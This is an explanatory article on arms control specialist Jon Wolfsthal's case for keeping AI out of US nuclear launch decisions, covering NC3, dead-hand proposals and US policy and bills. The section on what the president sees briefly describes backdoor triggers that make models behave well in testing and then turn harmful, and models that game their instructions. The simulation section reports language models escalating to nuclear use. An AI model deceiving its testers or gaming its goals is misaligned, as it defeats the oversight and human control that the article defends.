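# Jon Wolfsthal's case for keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions

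## Who Jon Wolfsthal is and how the United States controls its nuclear weapons

Jon B. Wolfsthal is an American arms control specialist who argues that people, not artificial intelligence (AI) systems, must keep effective control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. He adds that having a human make the final decision is not enough if machines have already shaped what that person sees and hears. He set out much of this view in two background papers for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the first written with the AI policy specialist Oliver Stephenson. The same volume summarises a February 2025 workshop of 30 nuclear and AI specialists, whose conclusions belong to the participants, not to Wolfsthal personally.

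Wolfsthal was an on-site monitor at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex, in 1995–96. He advised Vice President Joe Biden on nuclear security from 2009 to 2012, and from 2014 to 2017 he was senior director for arms control and nonproliferation at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy. In government, he helped guide US nuclear targeting and deterrence policy, according to *FAS Taps Jon B. Wolfsthal as New Director of Global Risk*, published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). He has also served on the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists board that sets the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic estimate of how close humanity is to catastrophe. In October 2023 he became director of global risk at FAS, a Washington think tank founded in 1945 by veterans of the wartime atomic bomb project. He was leaving that post by February 2026,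 when The Point's *AUKUS alliances and a world sliding back toward nuclear brinkmanship* quoted him on the end of the last US–Russian arms treaty.

### Five functions and a double requirement

The United States has more than 3,700 nuclear weapons. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the collection of sensors, networks, procedures and people through which the country detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and transmits orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, cites an estimate that NC3 includes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes these systems as a patchwork that the armed services built over decades, one programme at a time.

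Wolfsthal and Stephenson divide NC3 into five functions, which match the Pentagon's list. Situation monitoring means collecting intelligence, warning of an attack and tracking friendly and hostile forces. Planning means writing war plans in advance, so that leaders lose less time in a crisis, and sometimes adapting those plans during the crisis. In decision-making, political and military leaders assess the situation, consult one another and consider using nuclear weapons. Force management is the daily work of training crews, maintaining weapons and keeping both ready. Force direction means sending the order to the forces, or telling them to stop.

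The risk an AI tool poses depends heavily on its function. A program that predicts when a component will fail belongs to force management, and participants in the FAS workshop saw little risk in it. They worried far more about using AI for planning, targeting and decision-making.

All five functions serve a requirement that specialists call always/never. The weapons must always work when the president properly orders their use, whatever state the country and its networks are in, and must never go off by accident or without presidential authority. Spare radio links and airborne command posts help a genuine order get through a damaged network, while codes and locks keep a false order out. The two demands conflict because every lock could also delay a genuine order. An AI tool can therefore help meet one demand while harming the other.

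Only the president has launch authority, the power to order the use of nuclear weapons. The president may ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers are obliged to obey only legal orders, but doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. A rule that keeps a human in the loop therefore depends heavily on one person. The president's sole authority goes back to a 1948 National Security Council paper. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* attributes it largely to policy tradition, whereas the Congressional Research Service treats it as inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief.

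### From satellite to launch crew

Long-range missiles launched from Russia would reach the United States in around 30 minutes. Missiles from submarines closer to the coast might take half as long.

The first sign would probably come from the Space-Based Infrared System, satellites that detect a rocket's heat within minutes of liftoff. Software has long helped with this kind of detection. According to *On the Precipice*, a study of AI and NC3 modernisation (Hays, 2026), satellites in the 1970s used automated recognition of infrared signatures to pick out missile plumes from the background. The previous generation of radars filtered returns automatically because unaided operators could not manage the clutter. Newer AI could help distinguish missiles from space debris or reflected sunlight. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms for sorting missile trajectories in cluttered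 surroundings.

Ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain then track the missiles in mid-flight. Another system merges the satellite and radar data to assess whether an attack is under way. It relies on "dual phenomenology", meaning two independent sources that use different physics, such as infrared light and radar. Something that causes a false reading in a heat sensor is unlikely to cause one in a radar at the same moment. US doctrine, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, calls for warning that is "unambiguous, reliable, accurate, timely, survivable, and enduring". AI could merge the data faster and perhaps more accurately, which might give leaders more time to confer. But Hays also warns that automating for speed may bypass the sensors that should corroborate the first alarm.

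If the warning still appears credible, officials hold a series of conferences over secure lines. They first assess the warning data. In a missile attack conference, they then confirm the details of the launch and coordinate the response, and in a final conference they oversee the sending of orders. The series can end early if the alarm is false. In 1979, a training tape error at NORAD, the US–Canadian warning command, led to a threat assessment conference but no missile attack conference.

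The president would join an emergency conference in which the defense secretary and senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, would describe the attack and explain the options. A military aide who is always close by carries the "football", a case that reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The president could choose one of these or, if time allowed, ask US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, for an alternative. Mechanical and administrative steps would take up some of the half hour, so some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide.

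Decision support would enter at this point. It is software that selects or interprets information, or recommends a course, for the human who formally decides. It might model how the crisis could escalate or simulate an adversary's reply to a strike. Hays rates crisis decision support as a high risk where leaders under time pressure treat its recommendations as authoritative. He gives a medium rating to software that only sorts and ranks information in command centres, because it also changes how leaders see the battle. Wolfsthal's warning about what the president sees and hears applies most directly to these few minutes.

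To order a strike, the president would first prove their identity with codes from a card called the "biscuit". The Pentagon's command centre and STRATCOM would then turn the order into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code, and send it by several routes at once. Aircraft with long trailing antennas transmit at very low frequencies that penetrate seawater, so submarines can receive it without surfacing. Launch crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold, and two people must confirm it and act. Most weapons also have an electronic lock, the permissive action link, which must receive an authorised code before the weapon can arm. Bombers can turn back after take-off, but crews cannot disable a land-based missile once it has left its silo.

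AI could help in this last stage by rerouting messages around jamming or a cyberattack faster than any operator. Hays points out that it could also accidentally route them past a key decision-maker, shifting part of that person's authority elsewhere. Software tuned for speed conflicts more plainly with the locks, which their designers meant to slow things down and leave room for human oversight.

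This sequence describes a president trying to launch before incoming warheads land. The Cold War system was built around that possibility, and Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, has said of it, "It's not designed to debate the decision." But the Congressional Research Service stresses that a president could also wait. Bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis, and missiles on submarines might survive an attack on US territory. A president who chose to use nuclear weapons first might face no incoming missiles at all. The ten-minute limit applies to a president trying to launch before warheads land, so an argument for AI that rests on that limit does not automatically apply to the other cases.

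### Rules, predictions and generated text

How much AI would change any of these steps depends on the kind of software. A rule-based program follows if/then instructions that people wrote. For example, it might raise an alert whenever a heat source exceeds a certain brightness and moves along a certain path. If the alert is false, an engineer can look up the rule that triggered it.

Machine learning does without most of those hand-written rules. The system learns its behaviour from patterns in large amounts of data, so it can respond in ways its designers did not anticipate. Wolfsthal and Stephenson note that even experts often cannot fully explain why it produced a given output. They also distinguish between predictive and generative AI. Predictive AI classifies things, spots anomalies or makes forecasts. In NC3 it might find military hardware in satellite images or flag something odd in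 early-warning data. Generative AI, which includes ChatGPT and Claude, produces new text, audio or video. It could write realistic training scenarios or recommend military action.

Predictive and generative models tend to fail in different ways. A predictive model often struggles when conditions differ from its training data, and there have been no real nuclear attacks on the United States to train one on. A generative model can produce false statements in fluent prose. An attacker who tampers with the training data can corrupt either kind. Wolfsthal and Stephenson also expect the distinction to blur as developers build AI agents, which make and carry out multistep plans with growing independence.

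The term "AI" has more than one meaning in this debate. The workshop summary counts rule-based programs as "classic AI", while Wolfsthal and Stephenson say that in discussions of NC3 the term generally refers to machine learning. Someone who reports that AI is already part of the US nuclear system may mean only rule-based programs, which would be neither new nor especially alarming.

### What is publicly known in 2026

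The US nuclear system already uses some AI, mostly for early warning. Wolfsthal and Stephenson wrote in 2025 that the US military had for years used narrow AI tools, which are built for one specific task, to process signals intelligence and early-warning data. The workshop summary describes classic AI that merges data for early warning, and says that the United States is probably exploring machine learning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* places "simpler forms" of AI in early-warning sensors, and adds that decision-support tools may follow as confidence grows. None of these sources establishes whether a generative model has any role in NC3, which Wolfsthal and Stephenson said public reporting left unclear.

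In January 2026 Hays wrote that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. But STRATCOM had begun to explore how AI could speed up human decisions. General Anthony Cotton, its commander until 2025, said any such use must keep a human in the loop, which has been stated US policy since 2022.

Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has been at least as keen on AI. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports his view that the first nation to harness AI responsibly for sensing, planning and command and control would gain a "profound, possibly existential advantage". He also wants its adoption to preserve human judgment. Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that, at STRATCOM's 2026 Deterrence Symposium, Correll listed the integration of AI and autonomous systems and the modernisation of NC3 among the Pentagon's current tasks. That list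 names no NC3 system that now contains AI, let alone one that advises a president.

The modernisation will probably decide how far AI spreads through NC3. The Congressional Budget Office has estimated that sustaining and modernising the system will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. Many components began as analog equipment, and the FAS workshop found much of the system too old to support AI in operations straight away. But Hays reports that the next satellites for nuclear communications have an open design that allows AI to be added later.

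Newer equipment also makes it harder for the military to decide which data to trust. Today's infrared warning satellites have passed a rigorous formal certification meant to ensure that they do exactly what their designers intended, even under attack. The Pentagon is now adding larger numbers of satellites that may feed NC3 without that certification. Hays observes that a signal from the certified satellites alone might be enough to wake the president. He leaves open how much weight the other data should carry, and how anyone could give the same assurance once AI helps merge data from both kinds of satellite.

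## Wolfsthal's arguments and the objections to them

Hardly anyone in government says that a machine should order a nuclear strike, so Wolfsthal's case against it is short. Most of his writing on AI deals with the harder question of what information software may give the people who make that decision.

### Why a machine should not order a launch

In the Federation of American Scientists volume, Wolfsthal and Stephenson give two reasons for caution that bear directly on launch authority. They write that machines "cannot feel or understand" what their advice and decisions would mean for people and societies. They also want great caution about any step that makes it harder to trace each decision to a responsible official, because nuclear operations have long depended on this.

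A language model can describe burns, fallout and famine in great detail, so the claim about understanding probably comes down to the claim about feeling. A machine has no city to lose and will not have to live with having given the order. How much this matters depends on whether dread has restrained leaders. Payne (2026) argues in *AI Arms and Influence* that intense fear underpinned how Kennedy and Khrushchev handled the Cuban missile crisis. But Payne also points out that the record covers only 80 years and that historians can study only crises that ended without nuclear use.

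Accountability is easier to defend, and the "dead hand" proposal challenges it most directly. In *America Needs a Dead Hand More Than Ever* (2024), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin renew a 2019 call, arguing that the United States needs an automated system to deter a nuclear attack. The name comes from a Soviet system, Perimeter, which may still operate in some form. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one and had no link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

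Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) explain the reasoning behind such proposals in *Delegating Destruction*. Hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to respond, so a surprise attack might cripple command and communications before anyone could order retaliation. An enemy who knows retaliation will come anyway has less reason to attack.

A dead hand would strengthen the "always" half of always/never at the expense of the "never" half. Today officials can dismiss a false reading on a conference call, but a fully automated system could launch in response to it. The Soviet designers did not go that far, since a person in the bunker still had to act. The United States also has other ways to make retaliation likely, including its submarines and a line of presidential succession. Someone would be responsible for switching the system on, but nobody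 would have judged that this particular attack was real and called for this particular reply. Wolfsthal and Stephenson want to be able to trace that judgement.

Lowther and McGiffin have defence in mind, but Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) warn in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that automation could also help an aggressor. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. A computer is indifferent to that unless someone programs it otherwise. Handing it the decision is like throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken. The indifference that Wolfsthal and Stephenson count against the machine would therefore make an aggressor's threats believable.

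Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO responded with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version Vladimir Putin kept control of the launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically.

The first experiment, with 800 members of the public, gave the clearest results. Those who read the automated version put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read the other version, and thought an accidental launch over 13 points more likely. About 20% of them strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, compared with 10.9% of the other group. For a second experiment, with about 1,060 people, the researchers removed a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. The automated threat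 was still more credible, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

The third experiment, with 117 members of parliament, had almost the opposite result. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both versions, so automation did not make the threat more credible to them. Yet they were about nine points less willing to cross the line when a machine was in charge. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs felt less sure of their estimates, or thought it would be easier to explain backing down from an unprecedented kind of threat.

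The participants were responding to an imaginary crisis, and they read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. In a real crisis, outsiders would struggle to verify that Putin had kept no override. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automation either. But if they are even partly right, a government might deliberately automate its launch decisions because it could benefit from doing so, and general agreement that the idea is reckless would not be enough to stop it.

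### What the president sees and hears

Wolfsthal told an interviewer that he worries less about a rogue AI starting a nuclear war than about people automating parts of the system. Such automation could create weaknesses for an adversary to exploit, or produce data and recommendations that people are not equipped to understand.

AI systems have exploitable weaknesses. Wolfsthal and Stephenson note that changes too small for a person to notice can fool a system. An attacker can also plant a hidden trigger, so that a model behaves well in testing but turns harmful when the trigger appears. Some systems also "game" their instructions, technically meeting a goal while defeating its purpose.

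Wolfsthal's best example of a misleading output compares two alerts that could describe the same satellite image. One is a green box that reads "missile fueling identified", and the other is a red flashing box that reads "missile launch preparation detected". The colour changes how urgent the news feels, but the wording probably matters more. A sensor can observe fuelling, whereas "launch preparation" is a guess about what the other side intends. A crew might fuel a missile for an exercise, or just to be seen doing it. The red box gives the president one interpretation without showing that there are others.

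People can also design bad displays, and a frightened analyst can write an alarming summary. Wolfsthal answers that officials have always handled information for leaders with extreme care, and that passing this job to AI brings unpredictable risks. How far that holds depends on the software. If a program can only trigger one of a dozen labels that people have written and tested in advance, much of the danger goes away. Generative software that writes a new summary for each crisis is riskier because nobody can test the summaries in advance.

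A bad display does more harm if people are inclined to believe it. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. The best-known counterexample appears in a paper in the same FAS volume by Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, which funded the workshop. On September 26, 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko showed several missiles heading for the USSR. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly suspected a glitch and did not report an attack to his superiors.

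Aguirre argues that disbelief like Petrov's is rare and that AI will make it rarer, particularly when time is short and stakes are high. Petrov's case shows that a human check can work, but an officer whose system had been right for years would have less reason than he did to suspect a glitch. Aguirre also mentions the opposite failure, in which sceptical staff ignore a machine that is correct. So simply training people to distrust AI would not solve the problem.

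There is a serious case for using AI in nuclear launch decisions. Breaking Defense (2025) raised the possibility that algorithms could process intelligence about an incoming strike faster, giving the president more time. Some participants in the FAS workshop liked this idea, but others feared that quick analysis would encourage quick decisions and leave leaders with less time than before. Participants also noted other ways to gain time, some possibly less risky than AI. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that current systems could overwhelm decision-makers with information in a crisis.

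Wolfsthal also objects to AI advisers on political grounds. Congress often confirms the president's senior civilian and military advisers or approves their promotions, which makes them part of the system of checks and balances. He calls their advantages over an AI "intangible". These advantages are also limited, since none of the advisers can veto a launch, but Congress can question them and they can lose their jobs. A practical difficulty is that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs might repeat an AI summary to the president in good faith, and would then be accountable for advice that came from software Congress never confirmed.

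### What the crisis simulations found

Payne's study, done at King's College London and published in February 2026, offers some evidence about what an AI would actually advise. Three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns.

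On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and announced an intention. It then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement, without seeing the opponent's choice. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more extreme one to imitate accidents.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. A single use was enough for even a long game to count, so the figure does not mean that the models chose a nuclear strike 95% of the time, as news coverage made it sound. Full strategic nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the accident rule raised extreme choices by GPT-5.2 to the maximum. No model picked any of the eight listed concessions, even when it was losing.

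The deadline results bear most on Wolfsthal's argument. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and never beat another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of the time. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. Still, a president who hears a missile warning has only minutes to decide. Testers who saw a model act with restraint when it had no deadline could be badly wrong about what it would advise then.

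GPT-5.2 described several tactical nuclear strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited". This is the reverse of the danger in Wolfsthal's screen example, because the calm words make an extreme step look modest.

The study has major limitations. Its rules favoured escalation, because the side that acted more aggressively generally gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. In some scenarios, a player was told that the opportunity might not come again. Payne says 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and newer models have since replaced all three. There were no human players for comparison, though Payne cites a 2024 experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China crisis. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, who worked on that experiment, told Politico that AI seems to understand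 escalation "but not de-escalation", as Futurism reported. She said researchers do not really know why.

Most importantly, Payne's models played the leaders themselves, while Wolfsthal is worried about AI that advises leaders. The simulations suggest that AI advice could be aggressive and could change sharply depending on how a question is framed. They cannot show whether a president would follow that advice.

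### Would a leader listen?

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) answers that no leader would hand a launch decision to AI. Politicians are confident in their own judgement, so they would not give up the most important decision of their lives or blindly follow a machine's advice when they disagreed with it. A democratic leader who proposed handing over the decision would face a public outcry, since only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch, and a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

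This argument is persuasive about launch authority, although Schwartz and Horowitz give one reason why a leader might hand over control on purpose. It is much weaker against Wolfsthal's concern about advice. The president in his screen example forms a judgement from what the screen shows, without ever deferring to a machine or overruling their own judgement. The Arms Control Association similarly warns that AI in many parts of the system could create false confidence in the information that reaches leaders.

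AI Frontiers concedes much of this. It accepts that AI errors and deception could cause leaders to miscalculate, and that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could leave less than ten minutes for a decision. It also says that leaders under pressure tend to "lock in" on the first ideas they hear. If so, whoever or whatever supplies the first idea has great influence, even over a very self-confident president.

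The two sides also disagree about what militaries are doing. AI Frontiers says they are not putting AI into nuclear decisions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, says that AI is being integrated into nuclear systems without adequate safeguards. Both could be true if the AI is going into sensors and communications, which Wolfsthal argues can also affect decisions.

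### Making a first strike look possible

According to AI Frontiers, militaries want AI for conventional war, where it helps them find moving targets that are hard to locate. Nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have usually chosen in advance. But some of the moving targets that are hard to locate are themselves nuclear weapons. Russia relies on mobile missiles, and China has increasingly put its nuclear weapons on submarines and bombers, partly so that an enemy cannot find them all.

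This is the basis of Wolfsthal's warning about a "splendid strike", in which the United States would use conventional weapons to destroy much of an adversary's nuclear force and missile defences to blunt any retaliation. It would still have most of its own nuclear weapons, and could use them to coerce the other side into submission. Russia has feared this for decades, and China more recently. Wolfsthal argues that AI targeting and rapid AI planning would make the United States seem more capable of such a strike. He sees a similar danger to American submarines if China combines large numbers of underwater drones with AI models of the ocean.

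The 2026 war between the United States and Iran gives a rough idea of how far AI-assisted targeting has advanced. AI Frontiers reports that US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, with AI helping to sort them. American drones then hunted hidden Iranian launchers for months. The hunt was fast, but Iran kept firing, and a disarming nuclear strike would have to destroy nearly all of an enemy's nuclear weapons almost at once. Wolfsthal's argument still holds, because it concerns what the other side believes. A government that fears losing its weapons has a reason to launch early or to consider a dead hand.

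Keeping a human in the loop does not reduce this danger, because the fear would be the same even if people made every decision in both capitals. Wolfsthal admits it is hard to imagine a president telling the Navy to stop getting better at finding Russian or Chinese submarines.

### Judging each use separately

Wolfsthal complains that debates about nuclear weapons are "theological", with people taking the side that fits what they already believe. He finds these debates more constructive when they focus on a specific application. Someone who distrusts automation in nuclear forces may not object to using it for maintenance. So he wants to judge each application by where it is used, what problem it is meant to solve and whether one's own country or an adversary is adopting it.

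Wolfsthal would start by keeping AI out of the uses that nearly every informed observer considers unacceptable or whose risks nobody can know, rather than by ranking every component of NC3. Launch authority is the clearest case, since the United States, Britain, France and China have all said that humans should stay in control. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) also distinguishes between uses, and sees benefits from AI in maintenance and operational planning.

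This seems a sensible way to get an agreement, but the uses that are easiest to ban are the ones governments want least. AI Frontiers makes this point about launch authority, arguing that leaders would never have considered giving it up. Wolfsthal worries more about warning displays and decision support, but informed people disagree about these uses, and his method provides no way to settle the disagreement. He told Politico that, as far as he could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on the subject either.

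Judging uses of AI one at a time could also miss their combined effect. One program might filter satellite images, another might rank the alerts and a third might summarise the top ten. Each could pass its own review, yet the president would see only what all three had let through. Wolfsthal and Stephenson recognise part of this problem when they warn that AI may become part of NC3 by default, as ordinary computing comes to depend on it. Lin's principle of assessing AI within a country's broader nuclear posture would help here.

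### If the AI is very good

In 2025 Wolfsthal described AI agents as "rudimentary", but added that the risks from powerful ones might be closer than they appeared. His description is already out of date, because agents now carry out long technical projects with little supervision. This raises the question of which of his arguments would still hold if AI became better than people at most of the work involved.

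Several of Wolfsthal's arguments would be weaker if AI improved. Developers may reduce its fluent false statements, poor performance in unfamiliar conditions and clumsy summaries. If AI could tell a real attack from a false alarm more reliably than any officer, keeping it out of early warning would be dangerous. Some workshop participants already thought that AI might correct human biases. Resistance to tampering is less certain to improve, because attackers will have better AI too.

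Other arguments hold even if the AI makes no mistakes. An excellent AI adviser would still have no responsibility to Congress or the public. AI that was very good at finding mobile missiles would make a disarming first strike look more feasible, so this danger grows as the technology improves. Leaders would probably also defer to a better system more, and with better reason. A president who knew that the system was nearly always right might keep the formal power to overrule it but never feel able to use it. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former officials discuss what happens when AI outperforms humans in areas where governments have insisted on a human in the loop.

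It would also be hard to prove that an AI's warnings and advice were reliable. People can check its answers in mathematics or programming, but they have no record of real nuclear attacks on the United States to check its warnings against, or of nuclear wars to check its advice against. Developers could test it on exercises, simulations and past false alarms, and it might do very well on all of them. The president would still have to decide, in a few minutes, whether those tests resembled the crisis at hand.

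## The 2022 US commitment and the attempts to make it law

The United States already has a rule about how much of this work people must do, stated in one sentence of the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the latest in a series of documents that set out US nuclear policy. The department promised to keep "a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

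"Informing" covers what happens before the president decides, and "executing" covers what happens afterward, from the coded message to the launch crew. Read literally, the promise applies to the red flashing box in Wolfsthal's example as well as to the launch order. It also applies to ending nuclear use, so software could not call off a strike by itself.

The word "critical" is weak because the department did not define it. One official could argue that merging radar and satellite data is critical to informing the president, and another that it is routine processing. The sentence also leaves unclear what the human has to do, so an officer with 30 seconds to click "confirm" on a machine's summary would arguably be in the loop.

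The sentence closes a paragraph about accidental and unauthorised launches and does not mention AI. In the same paragraph, the department wrote that US forces can withstand a first attack, so the country does not rely on launching while under attack, although it keeps the ability to do so. It said there would be "time for full deliberation" in the most plausible scenarios. If that is right, a president could usually take longer than the ten-minute deadline that makes AI advice look so attractive.

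### What the promise binds

A Nuclear Posture Review is policy, not law. Pentagon officials follow it because their superiors expect them to, and a president can replace it without asking Congress. Outsiders would also have trouble spotting a breach, since most details of NC3 are secret.

A senior Trump administration official told Politico in 2025 that the administration "supports the need to maintain human control over nuclear weapons" (Hirsh, 2025, *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*). This is weaker than the 2022 commitment, because a president could control the weapons while getting all the relevant information from software.

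A second written version of the rule, explicitly about AI, appeared in the framework that accompanied President Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum 25 on the use of AI in national security. The framework barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from the same actions, both those that inform a decision and those that execute it. In June 2026 President Trump replaced the memorandum "and associated guidance" with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

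The public text of the new memorandum never mentions nuclear weapons. It requires military AI to be controllable, keeps commanders accountable and defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals", which implies people. It also orders a classified annex, which might contain nuclear rules. The privacy group EPIC titled its critical account *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). That description fits the public record on nuclear weapons, because the ban written specifically for AI is gone and the memorandum's public text does not replace it. However, the memorandum does not revoke the Nuclear Posture Review.

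### Why Wolfsthal says there is no guidance

In September 2025, Wolfsthal complained to Hirsh that the Pentagon had no standing guidance on AI in NC3, echoing the Federation of American Scientists' workshop report from that June. The complaint is puzzling at first, because the US had made its commitment in 2022 and the 2024 ban was still in force.

The complaint makes sense if "guidance" means instructions that someone can apply. Suppose an officer is buying software to merge data from two kinds of satellite. The officer could not learn from the 2022 sentence how accurate the software must be, who should test it, or whether the person checking its output needs to see the raw data. Wolfsthal called the human-in-the-loop promise a "bumper sticker" and said, "We don't know what we mean by it."

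The obvious place for such instructions is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, but according to Wolfsthal, in Hirsh's article, it does not yet apply specifically to nuclear weapons. The department issued the directive in 2012 and updated it in 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", though a senior official can grant a waiver.

Even if it did, the directive would not cover most of what worries Wolfsthal. It applies to weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Software that labels a satellite image or ranks the president's options does not engage targets. A general could therefore comply with the directive while relying on an untested AI summary of an incoming attack.

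Trump's 2026 memorandum gave the Pentagon until early September, 90 days, to update the directive. It calls for systems that respect the chain of command, but not for extending the directive to nuclear command. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official who says a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". As in 2022, the scope of the commitment depends on the word "critical", which is not defined.

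### The Block Act

Members of Congress first tried to turn the 2022 promise into law in April 2023. Senator Ed Markey introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* in the Senate with Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders. Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck backed the same measure in the House. Buck was a Republican, and the American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), lists five Republican and 20 Democratic cosponsors.

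The bill opens with findings, which explain its purpose but create no duties. One quotes the 2022 sentence in full. Another cites a recommendation by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorise nuclear use, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China. The "sense of Congress" that follows is also non-binding. It contains the bill's plainest statement, that AI should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

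The binding part would ban spending federal money to use an autonomous weapons system that is not under "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a nuclear launch. Controlling money is one of Congress's strongest powers over the military. But the ban covers only the use of such a system, so the Pentagon might still be able to design and build one.

The ban's scope depends on two definitions. The bill uses the definition of "autonomous weapons system" in Directive 3000.09 as of the day the bill becomes law, so the Pentagon could not later weaken the ban by rewriting the directive. The bill defines meaningful human control as human control over selecting and engaging targets, and over the "time, location, and manner of use".

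This would probably rule out a dead hand. Adam Lowther, who wants one, told Hirsh that the president should walk through scenarios in advance and have the system programmed with the resulting choices, so that it would respond automatically if it lost contact with the president. A person would have chosen the targets and the manner of the attack, but sensor readings would determine when it happened.

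The ban would do much less to limit AI advice. In Wolfsthal's screen example, the president picks the targets, the time and the weapons, and so has meaningful human control as the bill defines it, however misleading the screen was. The bill quotes the whole 2022 promise in its findings but enforces mainly the "executing" half, although ExecutiveGov described it as codifying the 2022 review. The exception is target selection, where the ban could affect planning software, but only if that software counts as part of an autonomous weapon.

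The bill never became law. The Senate version went to the Armed Services Committee on May 1, 2023, the last action BillTrack50 (2023) records. The House version was referred to two committees and went no further, according to LegiScan's *US SB1394* (2023). Both versions expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### What Congress has passed and what it is considering

Congress did pass a narrower provision in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. Section 1638 declares it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, whether in how weapons work, how messages from command authorities are checked, or the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. The section is law, but it is a statement of policy with no spending ban or penalty. It also deals mainly with what happens after the president decides.

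The need for binding law grew in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Under that rule, a vendor cannot refuse a use merely because it conflicts with a policy document. The AI company Anthropic then refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon retaliated. That dispute helps explain why the bills that followed put nuclear launch on a short list with those two subjects.

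Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the first of them, S.4113, on March 17, 2026. The bill, the U.S. Congress' *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, would prohibit the Defense Department from using AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". AIP's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) lists no cosponsors for the bill and no action after its introduction.

In *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), a one-page explanation from her office, Senator Slotkin argues that the *decision* to launch should remain with the president "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". Better AI would not undermine a ban justified this way. But the bill prohibits AI in the *execution* of a launch, which is a different step. Taken literally, that could outlaw software that reroutes a genuine launch order around jamming, and it might allow software that recommends the order. A court or a Pentagon lawyer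 would probably read the clause in light of its purpose, but Slotkin could avoid the problem by naming both steps.

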